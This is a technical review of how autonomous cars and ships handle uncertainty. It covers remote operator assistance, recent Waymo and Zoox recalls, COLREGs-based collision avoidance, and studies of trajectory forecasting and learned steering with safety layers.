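Motional's letter includes a rare figure on what operators help with. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common, and it doesn't show how often the cars need help overall.

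None of the seven companies would disclose that rate, and Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* rightly criticises them for this. Without knowing the rate of requests, how long each one takes and the number of operators, outsiders can't estimate how much extra demand a fleet could handle. The companies argue that the figures are commercially sensitive, but they could still share them confidentially with regulators, along with the results of a simulated surge.

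An operator's answer can also be wrong. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that received incorrect information from a remote operator and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies had given assurances that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This car evidently didn't, so developers can't rely on a human answer as the final safety check.

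### Recalls in 2026

Two recent recalls concern what the car does after it meets a hazard. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, the company reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Better detection alone would not fix this, because the car had already detected the possible hazard but responded too weakly. A graded fallback must switch from slowing to stopping while there is still enough dry road to stop on.

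The other recall followed an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke covering an active fire scene. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says no cones closed off the area. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out before first responders blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

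Zoox doesn't describe an uncertainty score in its account of the incident. But a car has reason to be cautious in smoke even without a score, because it can measure how far ahead it can see. As with the hidden vehicle beyond the hilltop, it could slow down until it could stop within that distance. Operators could then help it find another route before it reached the firefighters.

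## Ships: slow manoeuvres, long forecasts and rules of the road

A car can usually stop within a few seconds if its system is unsure what another driver will do, but a ship's system has to choose a manoeuvre minutes ahead, often before the other vessel has done anything to show whether the forecast is right. Nearby crews also assume that everyone will follow the COLREGs, so a manoeuvre meant to be cautious can be dangerous if they don't expect it.

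### Closest point of approach

Navigators judge the risk of collision by the *closest point of approach* (CPA), the point at which two vessels will be nearest to each other if both hold their course and speed. They look at the time until then (TCPA) and the distance between the vessels at that moment (DCPA). With $p$ for the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and $v$ for its relative velocity,

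$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{p \cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = \lVert p + v\,\text{TCPA} \rVert$$

Hansen, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic COLREGs Evaluation for Safe Navigation under Uncertainty*, simulate a crossing that shows how this works. A ship heads north at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots). Another vessel is 1,250 metres further north and 1,000 metres to the east, heading west at the same speed. Seen from the ship, it moves 10 metres south and 10 metres west every second, so

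$$\text{TCPA} = \frac{1250 \times 10 + 1000 \times 10}{10^2 + 10^2} = 112.5 \text{ seconds}$$

By then the other vessel has moved 1,125 metres in each direction relative to the ship. It is now 125 metres north and 125 metres west of the ship, or 177 metres away. Hansen and colleagues count anything within five ship lengths as a collision risk, which is 150 metres for the 30-metre ship in this example. On these figures, there is no collision risk. But if the other vessel is travelling at 9 metres per second, the two will pass only 93 metres apart.

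### Minutes instead of seconds

*Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* (Schöller, 2026) forecasts ten minutes ahead because a navigator would want about that much time to respond to a hazard. This is 200 times as long as the three-second forecast in the left-turn example.

A vessel at 15 knots covers 4.6 kilometres in ten minutes. If the forecast has its course wrong by 5 degrees, the predicted position is off by about 400 metres at the end of that time. An error of one knot in its speed shifts the predicted position by about 310 metres. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second, a 5-degree error shifts the predicted position by only 4 metres after three seconds.

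Ships also respond slowly. Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024), in *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, simulated a 175-metre container ship travelling at about 20 knots. Their figures imply that the ship moves roughly 960 metres forward while turning through 90 degrees, which takes at least a minute and a half. They kept the rudder angle to 10 degrees to limit rolling, so a ship using more rudder could probably turn in less space. By comparison, the car in the earlier braking examples stops in 2.5 seconds and less than 19 metres.

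Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* that a ship has to anticipate hazards early because its inertia makes quick corrections difficult.

### What the other crew expects

Four of the COLREGs matter most for a fallback. The table covers power-driven vessels.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
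|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any action to avoid a collision | Act clearly and in ample time |
| 14 | Two vessels meet nearly head-on | Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side |
| 15 | Two vessels cross | The one with the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and avoids crossing ahead |
| 17 | The other vessel has to give way | Hold course and speed if possible |

The *stand-on* vessel is the one that must hold its course and speed. Rule 17 lets it act once it is clear that the other vessel is not giving way, and requires it to act when the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. When it acts, it should try not to turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation, so slowing down can be a lawful fallback.

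Each crew relies on these duties when it plans its own manoeuvre. If the stand-on vessel stops without warning, it may be in the path of a give-way vessel that is already steering to pass behind it. A series of small course changes is also confusing, because the other crew may not notice them or may mistake them for ordinary drift.

### A ship that has to give way

Suppose the cargo ship from the earlier example is heading north at 12 knots. The vessel approaching from starboard is heading west at the same speed, and both will reach the crossing point in ten minutes. As before, the learned predictor wrongly forecasts a turn towards the harbour.

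The table uses invented figures to show how close the two vessels come with each fallback. It assumes that a 30-degree turn takes effect after one minute, that the ship needs five minutes to slow to half speed, and that an operator needs five minutes to understand the situation before ordering the turn.

| Fallback | Started 10 minutes before the crossing | Started 3 minutes before |
|---|---|---|
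| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 1,220 m | 270 m |
| Slow to half speed | 1,240 m | 140 m |
| Hold course and call an operator | 540 m | Collision |
| Hold course and speed | Collision | Collision |

Ten minutes ahead, turning and slowing down work about equally well, though another crew will notice a 30-degree turn more easily than a gradual loss of speed. Three minutes ahead, turning is clearly better, but the turn would need to be sharper than 30 degrees. Calling an operator before turning uses up half the available time. It would be safer to start the turn and then call the operator, who can cancel it if the other vessel heads for the harbour.

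The fallback also needs a forecast, and the obvious choice is to assume that the other vessel will hold its course and speed. According to Schöller, the radar plotting aids on most large ships already make this assumption. In this situation, Rule 17 also requires the other vessel to hold its course and speed. A straight-line forecast is therefore a better basis for the give-way ship's decision than a learned one that predicts a convenient turn.

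Because the learned predictor may be wrong even when its predicted uncertainty is low, the ship could make the straight-line check in every crossing, much as Pek and Althoff's cars always keep a checked fallback. This would cause some unnecessary detours. A ship that steers 30 degrees off its original course for ten minutes ends up about 1.9 kilometres to the side of its route, although it could turn back as soon as the other vessel was clearly turning.

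### A ship that should hold its course

Suppose the other vessel is instead on the cargo ship's port side, heading east, which makes the cargo ship the stand-on vessel. Ten minutes before the crossing, the other crew starts a 30-degree turn to starboard to pass behind the cargo ship. At the same time, the cargo ship's gate reacts to an uncertain forecast.

| What the cargo ship does | Closest distance |
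|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 1,220 m |
| Slows to half speed over five minutes | 520 m |
| Turns 30 degrees to port | Collision |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 2,360 m |

Slowing down worked well for the give-way ship, but here it more than halves the distance, because the cargo ship stays longer in the water that the other vessel is steering towards. A turn to port cancels the other vessel's turn and puts the two back on a collision course. In reality the other crew would probably notice and respond, but then both ships would be reacting to each other at shorter range.

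For a stand-on ship, the best first response to uncertainty is usually to hold course and speed and prepare a turn to starboard. Calling an operator suits this situation better than the last one, because the ship is following the rules while the operator assesses the situation. But if the other vessel hasn't started to give way by the last moment when a turn to starboard would leave enough room, the cargo ship has to turn.

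The same uncertainty score should therefore lead to different actions depending on which ship has to give way. A gate that can only fall back to reducing speed would be right in only one of these two encounters.

### Doubt about who gives way

Sometimes it is unclear which duty the ship has. In another encounter that Hansen and colleagues simulated, a vessel approaches from 1,000 metres away, almost dead ahead. It is half a degree outside the 5-degree sector to port in which the researchers treat an encounter as head-on, and the two vessels will pass 48 metres apart unless one of them manoeuvres. According to the measurements, the other vessel is crossing from port, so the ship should hold its course. If the bearing were slightly different, the encounter would be head-on and both vessels would have to turn to starboard.

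Hansen and colleagues deal with this by sampling many possible positions, courses and speeds for the other vessel from the tracker's uncertainty. They apply the rules to each sample and count how often the ship would have to give way. It would have to do so in 0.6% of the samples at a tenth of their baseline uncertainty, and in about 52% at the baseline.

Under the COLREGs, a navigator who is unsure whether an encounter is head-on must assume that it is. Rule 7 says that if there is any doubt about the risk of collision, "such risk shall be deemed to exist". These rules are already a kind of gate, but they don't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it, and software needs a numerical threshold.

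Hansen and colleagues consider having a ship act whenever the probability that it must give way is at least 5%. By their tables, a ship using this threshold would give way in 17 of 18 simulated cases (three encounters at six levels of uncertainty). They also argue that the threshold must be below 25%. If a collision risk is 50% likely and the two possible duties are equally likely, the probability of having to give way is 25%, and they argue that the ship should still give way. They leave the exact threshold to the developer.

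A low threshold makes sense when two vessels meet nearly head-on, because Rule 14 calls for a turn to starboard, and that turn is unlikely to do harm if the other vessel is actually crossing from port. It makes less sense if giving way means slowing down in front of a vessel that is about to pass behind.

### When more uncertainty lowers the calculated risk

In the crossing with a DCPA of 177 metres, Hansen and colleagues found that the calculated probability of a collision first rose and then fell as uncertainty about the other vessel increased. A fallback triggered by a high collision probability may therefore not activate when uncertainty is very large.

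| Uncertainty, relative to the baseline | Probability of passing within 150 m |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% |
| 1 | 39.5% |
| 1.5 | 33.1% |
| 2 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 12.9% |

The other vessel's speed largely explains this. If everything else is as measured, the vessels pass within 150 metres of each other only if that speed is between about 6.6 and 9.7 metres per second. The measured speed is 10 metres per second, so when uncertainty is very low, the true speed is almost certainly just above this range. When uncertainty is moderate, much of the probability falls inside the range. When uncertainty is very high, most of the probability falls well above or below the range, at speeds where the vessels miss each other by a wide margin.

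The arithmetic is correct, but it makes a poor alarm. With a threshold of 20%, the gate would trigger at the baseline and switch off when the tracking became five times worse. A ship that has nearly lost track of a vessel a kilometre away has more reason to be careful. The gate should also have a separate limit on the uncertainty itself, at least for nearby vessels. Another option is to keep clear of a region that contains the other vessel's likely positions, since that region grows with the uncertainty.

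### Forecasts from AIS records

All these calculations assume that vessels travel in straight lines, which is often wrong near the coast, where shipping routes bend. Learned predictors can forecast these bends. Schöller's predictor uses AIS positions from Danish waters, resampled to one every 20 seconds. Its inputs are about five minutes of a vessel's track and a heat map of earlier traffic in the surrounding 8 by 8 kilometres. It outputs three quantiles for each future position; the middle one is the forecast, and the outer two bound a 95% interval. He wrote the paper in 2021 and posted it in 2026, so it reflects what was possible five years ago.

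He trained the model on 1.6 million tracks from three areas. He tested it in two of those areas, using a different month, and in an area outside the training data in the Øresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden.

| Test area and method | Average error | Error after 10 minutes | Share inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Belt, with heat map | 137 m | 289 m | 94.6% |
| Falsterborev, with heat map | 119 m | 257 m | 95.2% |
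| Øresund, with heat map | 291 m | 724 m | 82.3% |
| Øresund, without heat map | 264 m | 648 m | 88.4% |
| Øresund, straight-line forecast | 279 m | 657 m | 3.0% |

The intervals were almost perfectly calibrated in familiar waters, but in the unfamiliar area they missed the true position nearly four times as often as they should. The forecasts there were also slightly worse than drawing a straight line. Relying on the 95% intervals in that area would lead to overconfidence that could not be detected from the intervals. A chart-based check that flags waters outside the training area would be easy to add to the uncertainty score.

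When Schöller trained the model on Øresund data from another month, its average error fell from 291 to 222 metres, but its stated uncertainty became less trustworthy, with the share of true positions inside the interval falling from 82.3% to 71.1%. Developers therefore have to check accuracy and stated uncertainty separately.

Conformal prediction could correct the intervals by widening them until they cover 95% of held-out tracks. But if developers used tracks from the Great Belt, the intervals would barely change, because they already have the right coverage there, and the problem in the Øresund would remain. Developers would need tracks from many different vessels in the waters where the ship will sail.

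A predictor could also learn the mistake in the cargo-ship example from the heat map. In one of Schöller's examples, a vessel makes a sudden turn along a shipping route. The model with the heat map predicts the turn, while the models without it predict that the vessel will go straight on. The heat map usually helps, but not when a vessel has a different destination from the usual traffic.

### Vessels that AIS doesn't show

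AIS forecasts leave out small craft without a transponder, though Schöller notes that fishing vessels longer than 15 metres must carry one. Transmissions can also fail or mislead because of radio interference, false signals or crews who switch the system off, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*. Vessels send position messages every 2 seconds to 3 minutes, depending on their speed and activity.

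The predictor's uncertainty score cannot account for a yacht that never appears in its input. The ship has to detect the yacht by radar or camera, and the predictor then has to forecast the movements of a type of vessel largely missing from its training data. Schöller used only positions as input so that the model could also work with radar or camera tracks, but he leaves data on small vessels such as sailing boats to future work. Until a predictor has such data, the gate could treat any radar contact without a matching AIS signal as a reason not to rely on the learned forecast.

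### How far ahead a forecast is reliable

Rastin, Donandt and Söffker (2025), in *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection*, asked how many minutes a forecast stays good enough to use. They tested three learned predictors on vessels travelling upstream along an 18-kilometre stretch of the Rhine. For each predictor, they estimated the longest horizon at which the error would stay below 20 metres with 90% probability, and took a cautious value to allow for uncertainty in the estimate.

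| Situation | Worst predictor | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 2.5 min | 3.5 min |
| Meeting one oncoming vessel | 2.6 min | 3.9 min |
| Overtaking one vessel | 1.7 min | 2.1 min |
| Being overtaken by one vessel | 1.5 min | 1.7 min |

The forecasts became unreliable soonest when vessels overtook one another, a manoeuvre that keeps them close together for a long time. Overtaking was also rare in the data, so the overall figure mostly describes easier encounters. The only predictor that accounted for surrounding traffic did worst overall, which suggests that giving a model relevant information doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use it.

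These horizons are somewhat generous, because Rastin and colleagues averaged the errors at each horizon before fitting their curve, which they acknowledge hides some of the scatter. The 20-metre limit was only an example. It makes sense on a river, but at sea a limit of several hundred metres might be fine.

A gate could easily include a horizon limit. In an overtaking situation, the planner could use the learned forecast for the first two minutes and assume a much wider range of positions after that. The gate would then not have to accept or reject a whole forecast.

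### Adding uncertainty to the plan

Several maritime planners use uncertainty continuously rather than only after an alarm. *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC* (Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen) starts with a planner that compares a fixed set of course and speed changes. For each option, the planner adds up penalties for a possible collision, for breaking the COLREGs and for leaving the planned route. It penalises turns to port more than turns to starboard.

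Their version multiplies the collision cost by an estimated probability. To estimate it, the system draws possible positions and velocities for the other vessel from the tracker's uncertainty, extends each one in a straight line, and checks whether it enters a safety zone around the ship. A filter smooths the result over time, so a few samples are enough. In one test, a vessel passed 45 metres from a stationary ship. With 100 samples, the estimated probability rose to just above 30% and fell as the vessel moved away.

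Tengesdal and colleagues considered a strict limit on the collision probability instead of a cost. They rejected it partly because there may be no option that satisfies the limit, whereas a planner that minimises cost always selects an option. But when every option is dangerous, the lowest-cost one may still lead to a collision, and they say this case would need extra handling. A separate fallback would be useful here. They estimate the probability with the same kind of sampling that Hansen and colleagues used, so a badly tracked vessel could have a lower collision cost than a moderately well-tracked one.

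Patil and colleagues use regions instead of probabilities. For each nearby vessel, their planner rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision if that vessel held its course and speed. It enlarges this set of velocities to cover the largest position and velocity errors it allows for. It also rules out velocities that would take the ship into shallow water, which matters for any fallback that depends on a turn to starboard.

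If no safe velocity remains, the planner slows the ship to a stop. A predictor's score does not trigger the stop directly, but greater uncertainty enlarges the forbidden sets and makes a stop more likely. Of these designs, this is the closest to an uncertainty gate. However, it stops the ship when the surrounding water is most crowded, and a ship that has lost its speed can hardly steer. Stopping is also what the crews around a stand-on ship least expect it to do.

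### Telling the steering system about the noise

Lee and colleagues tested whether a learned steering system works better when its inputs include the sensor's noise level. They trained the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and learns from rewards. The ship followed a straight path towards one stationary obstacle, which it detected with a simulated lidar. In each training run, the variance of the distance measurements was between 0 and 25 square metres. They compared a version of the system that received this variance as an input with one that did not.

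The informed version steered more cautiously as the noise increased, while the uninformed version steered almost the same way at every noise level. When both were tested with more noise than in training, the informed version stayed within its limits up to a variance of 58 square metres, 132% above the training maximum, while the uninformed version failed at 44 square metres, 76% above it.

The two percentages describe different failures. The informed version eventually strayed more than 12.7 metres from its path before it had detected the obstacle. It never came too close to the obstacle, passing about 62 metres away at the highest noise level within its limits, compared with 40 metres without noise. The uninformed version kept to its path but passed within 12.7 metres of the obstacle. The safety difference between the two versions is therefore larger than the percentages suggest. However,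 the percentages refer to variance, which exaggerates the change in the noise. The typical measurement error rose from 5 metres in the noisiest training runs to 7.6 metres for the informed version and 6.6 metres for the uninformed version.

Lee and colleagues also gave the informed version noisy measurements with a variance falsely reported as zero. It steered roughly as it did with a perfect sensor, apart from some jitter. It had learned to respond to the reported variance, not to the noise itself. If a sensor or tracker understates its own error, a system like this will leave too little room.

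### When the tracker's uncertainty is wrong

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, address this problem for small uncrewed boats. Their tracker, a Kalman filter, combines noisy measurements into an estimate of each vessel's position and velocity. It also outputs a covariance matrix $P^f$, which describes how large it expects its errors to be. The system then makes a second estimate, $\hat P^m$, from how far new measurements fall from the positions that the filter predicted. A *trust factor* compares the two:

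$$t = \frac{1}{\lVert P^f - \hat P^m \rVert + 1}$$

$t$ is 1 if they agree and 0.2 if the normalised difference is 4. When several vessels pose a risk, the system uses the lowest $t$ among them.

The trust factor affects only training. The steering system learns partly from a network called the critic, which estimates how well things will go from a given situation. Zhang and colleagues multiply the critic's training loss by the trust factor $t$, so an example with $t = 0.2$ counts a fifth as much as a fully trusted one. This keeps the critic from learning too much from situations the tracker misjudged.

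Once the boat is under way, the second error estimate is used to set safety margins. A separate safety layer checks every steering command, using a covariance at least as large as both $P^f$ and $\hat P^m$. For another vessel at distance $d$, it works out a cone of directions of relative motion that could lead to a collision. With $R$ for the safety radius and $e$ for the largest likely position error, here assumed equal in all directions, half the width of the cone is

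$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{e}{d-e} + \arcsin\frac{R}{d-e}$$

With the paper's safety radius of 2.2 metres and a vessel 15 metres away, the half-width is 8.4 degrees if the position is exact. With a possible error of 2 metres, it grows to 18.5 degrees.

A wider cone could rule out every direction in heavy traffic, as happens with worst-case planners on the road. The safety layer therefore allows some velocities inside the cone if the boat still has enough room to brake or turn away. Among the permitted commands, it picks the one closest to what the learned system proposed, with an added preference for starboard in head-on and give-way crossing encounters. When no command satisfies every limit, the layer can relax limits at a penalty, so it doesn't guarantee safety in dense traffic.

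### Results with up to ten ships

Zhang and colleagues first tested the learned steering system without the safety layer, among three to six other vessels. For three seconds in each run, they made the measurement errors ten times as large and delayed the measurements by two seconds, without adjusting the filter. The system reached its goal in 91.4% of runs, compared with 79.7% for a standard version and 86.1% for a version whose critic learned to estimate its own uncertainty but lacked the trust factor. The comparison with the second version is the fairest, and that difference wasn't statistically significant because results varied a lot between training runs.

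The evidence for the safety layer is stronger. In scenarios with three to ten other vessels, the success rate was 83.6% without a safety layer, 88.0% with a rival layer and 93.6% with the new one. With ten vessels, more than the system was trained on, the success rate was 68.5% with the rival layer and 82.0% with the new one, which still failed in 36 of 200 scenarios.

The boat had more trouble following the COLREGs, complying in only 52.3% of head-on and give-way crossing encounters, up from 49.0% before the safety layer was added. A boat can avoid a collision and still act too late or pass on the wrong side, and a real crew might respond to that in ways the simulation doesn't model.

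The simulated vessels couldn't respond, because each held a constant speed and course while moving. This lets Zhang and colleagues study tracking errors in isolation, but it leaves out errors in forecasting what another crew will do. A vessel that turned unexpectedly could make the straight-line prediction wrong even if the tracker had its present position exactly right. The boats were 2 metres long, in a square 32 metres across. For a 175-metre ship, the same layout would put ten other ships in a square 2.8 kilometres across, but real ships of that size don't stop or turn like scaled-up boats.

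The design also differs from a gate in that it keeps the same learned steering system in use throughout. It changes how much the system learns from doubtful data and how much room it leaves. If the system's basic judgement is wrong, the safety layer can correct individual commands, but nothing replaces the plan behind them.

### No sea trial of an uncertainty gate

No published sea trial appears to have tested a ship that switches to a separate fallback because its trajectory predictor is uncertain. Schöller, Rastin and their colleagues tested forecasts on recorded traffic, while Hansen, Tengesdal, Patil, Lee, Zhang and their colleagues tested collision avoidance in simulations. None of them reports how often an uncertainty trigger would miss a harmful misprediction or raise a false alarm.

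A useful trial would have to include vessels that break the local pattern, such as one that passes the harbour entrance where most others turn in. It would record when the gate triggered, which duty the ship had then, and how close the vessels came. Human crews would also have to control the other vessels, at least in a ship simulator, because a fallback that looks safe on a plot may still lead them to turn the wrong way.
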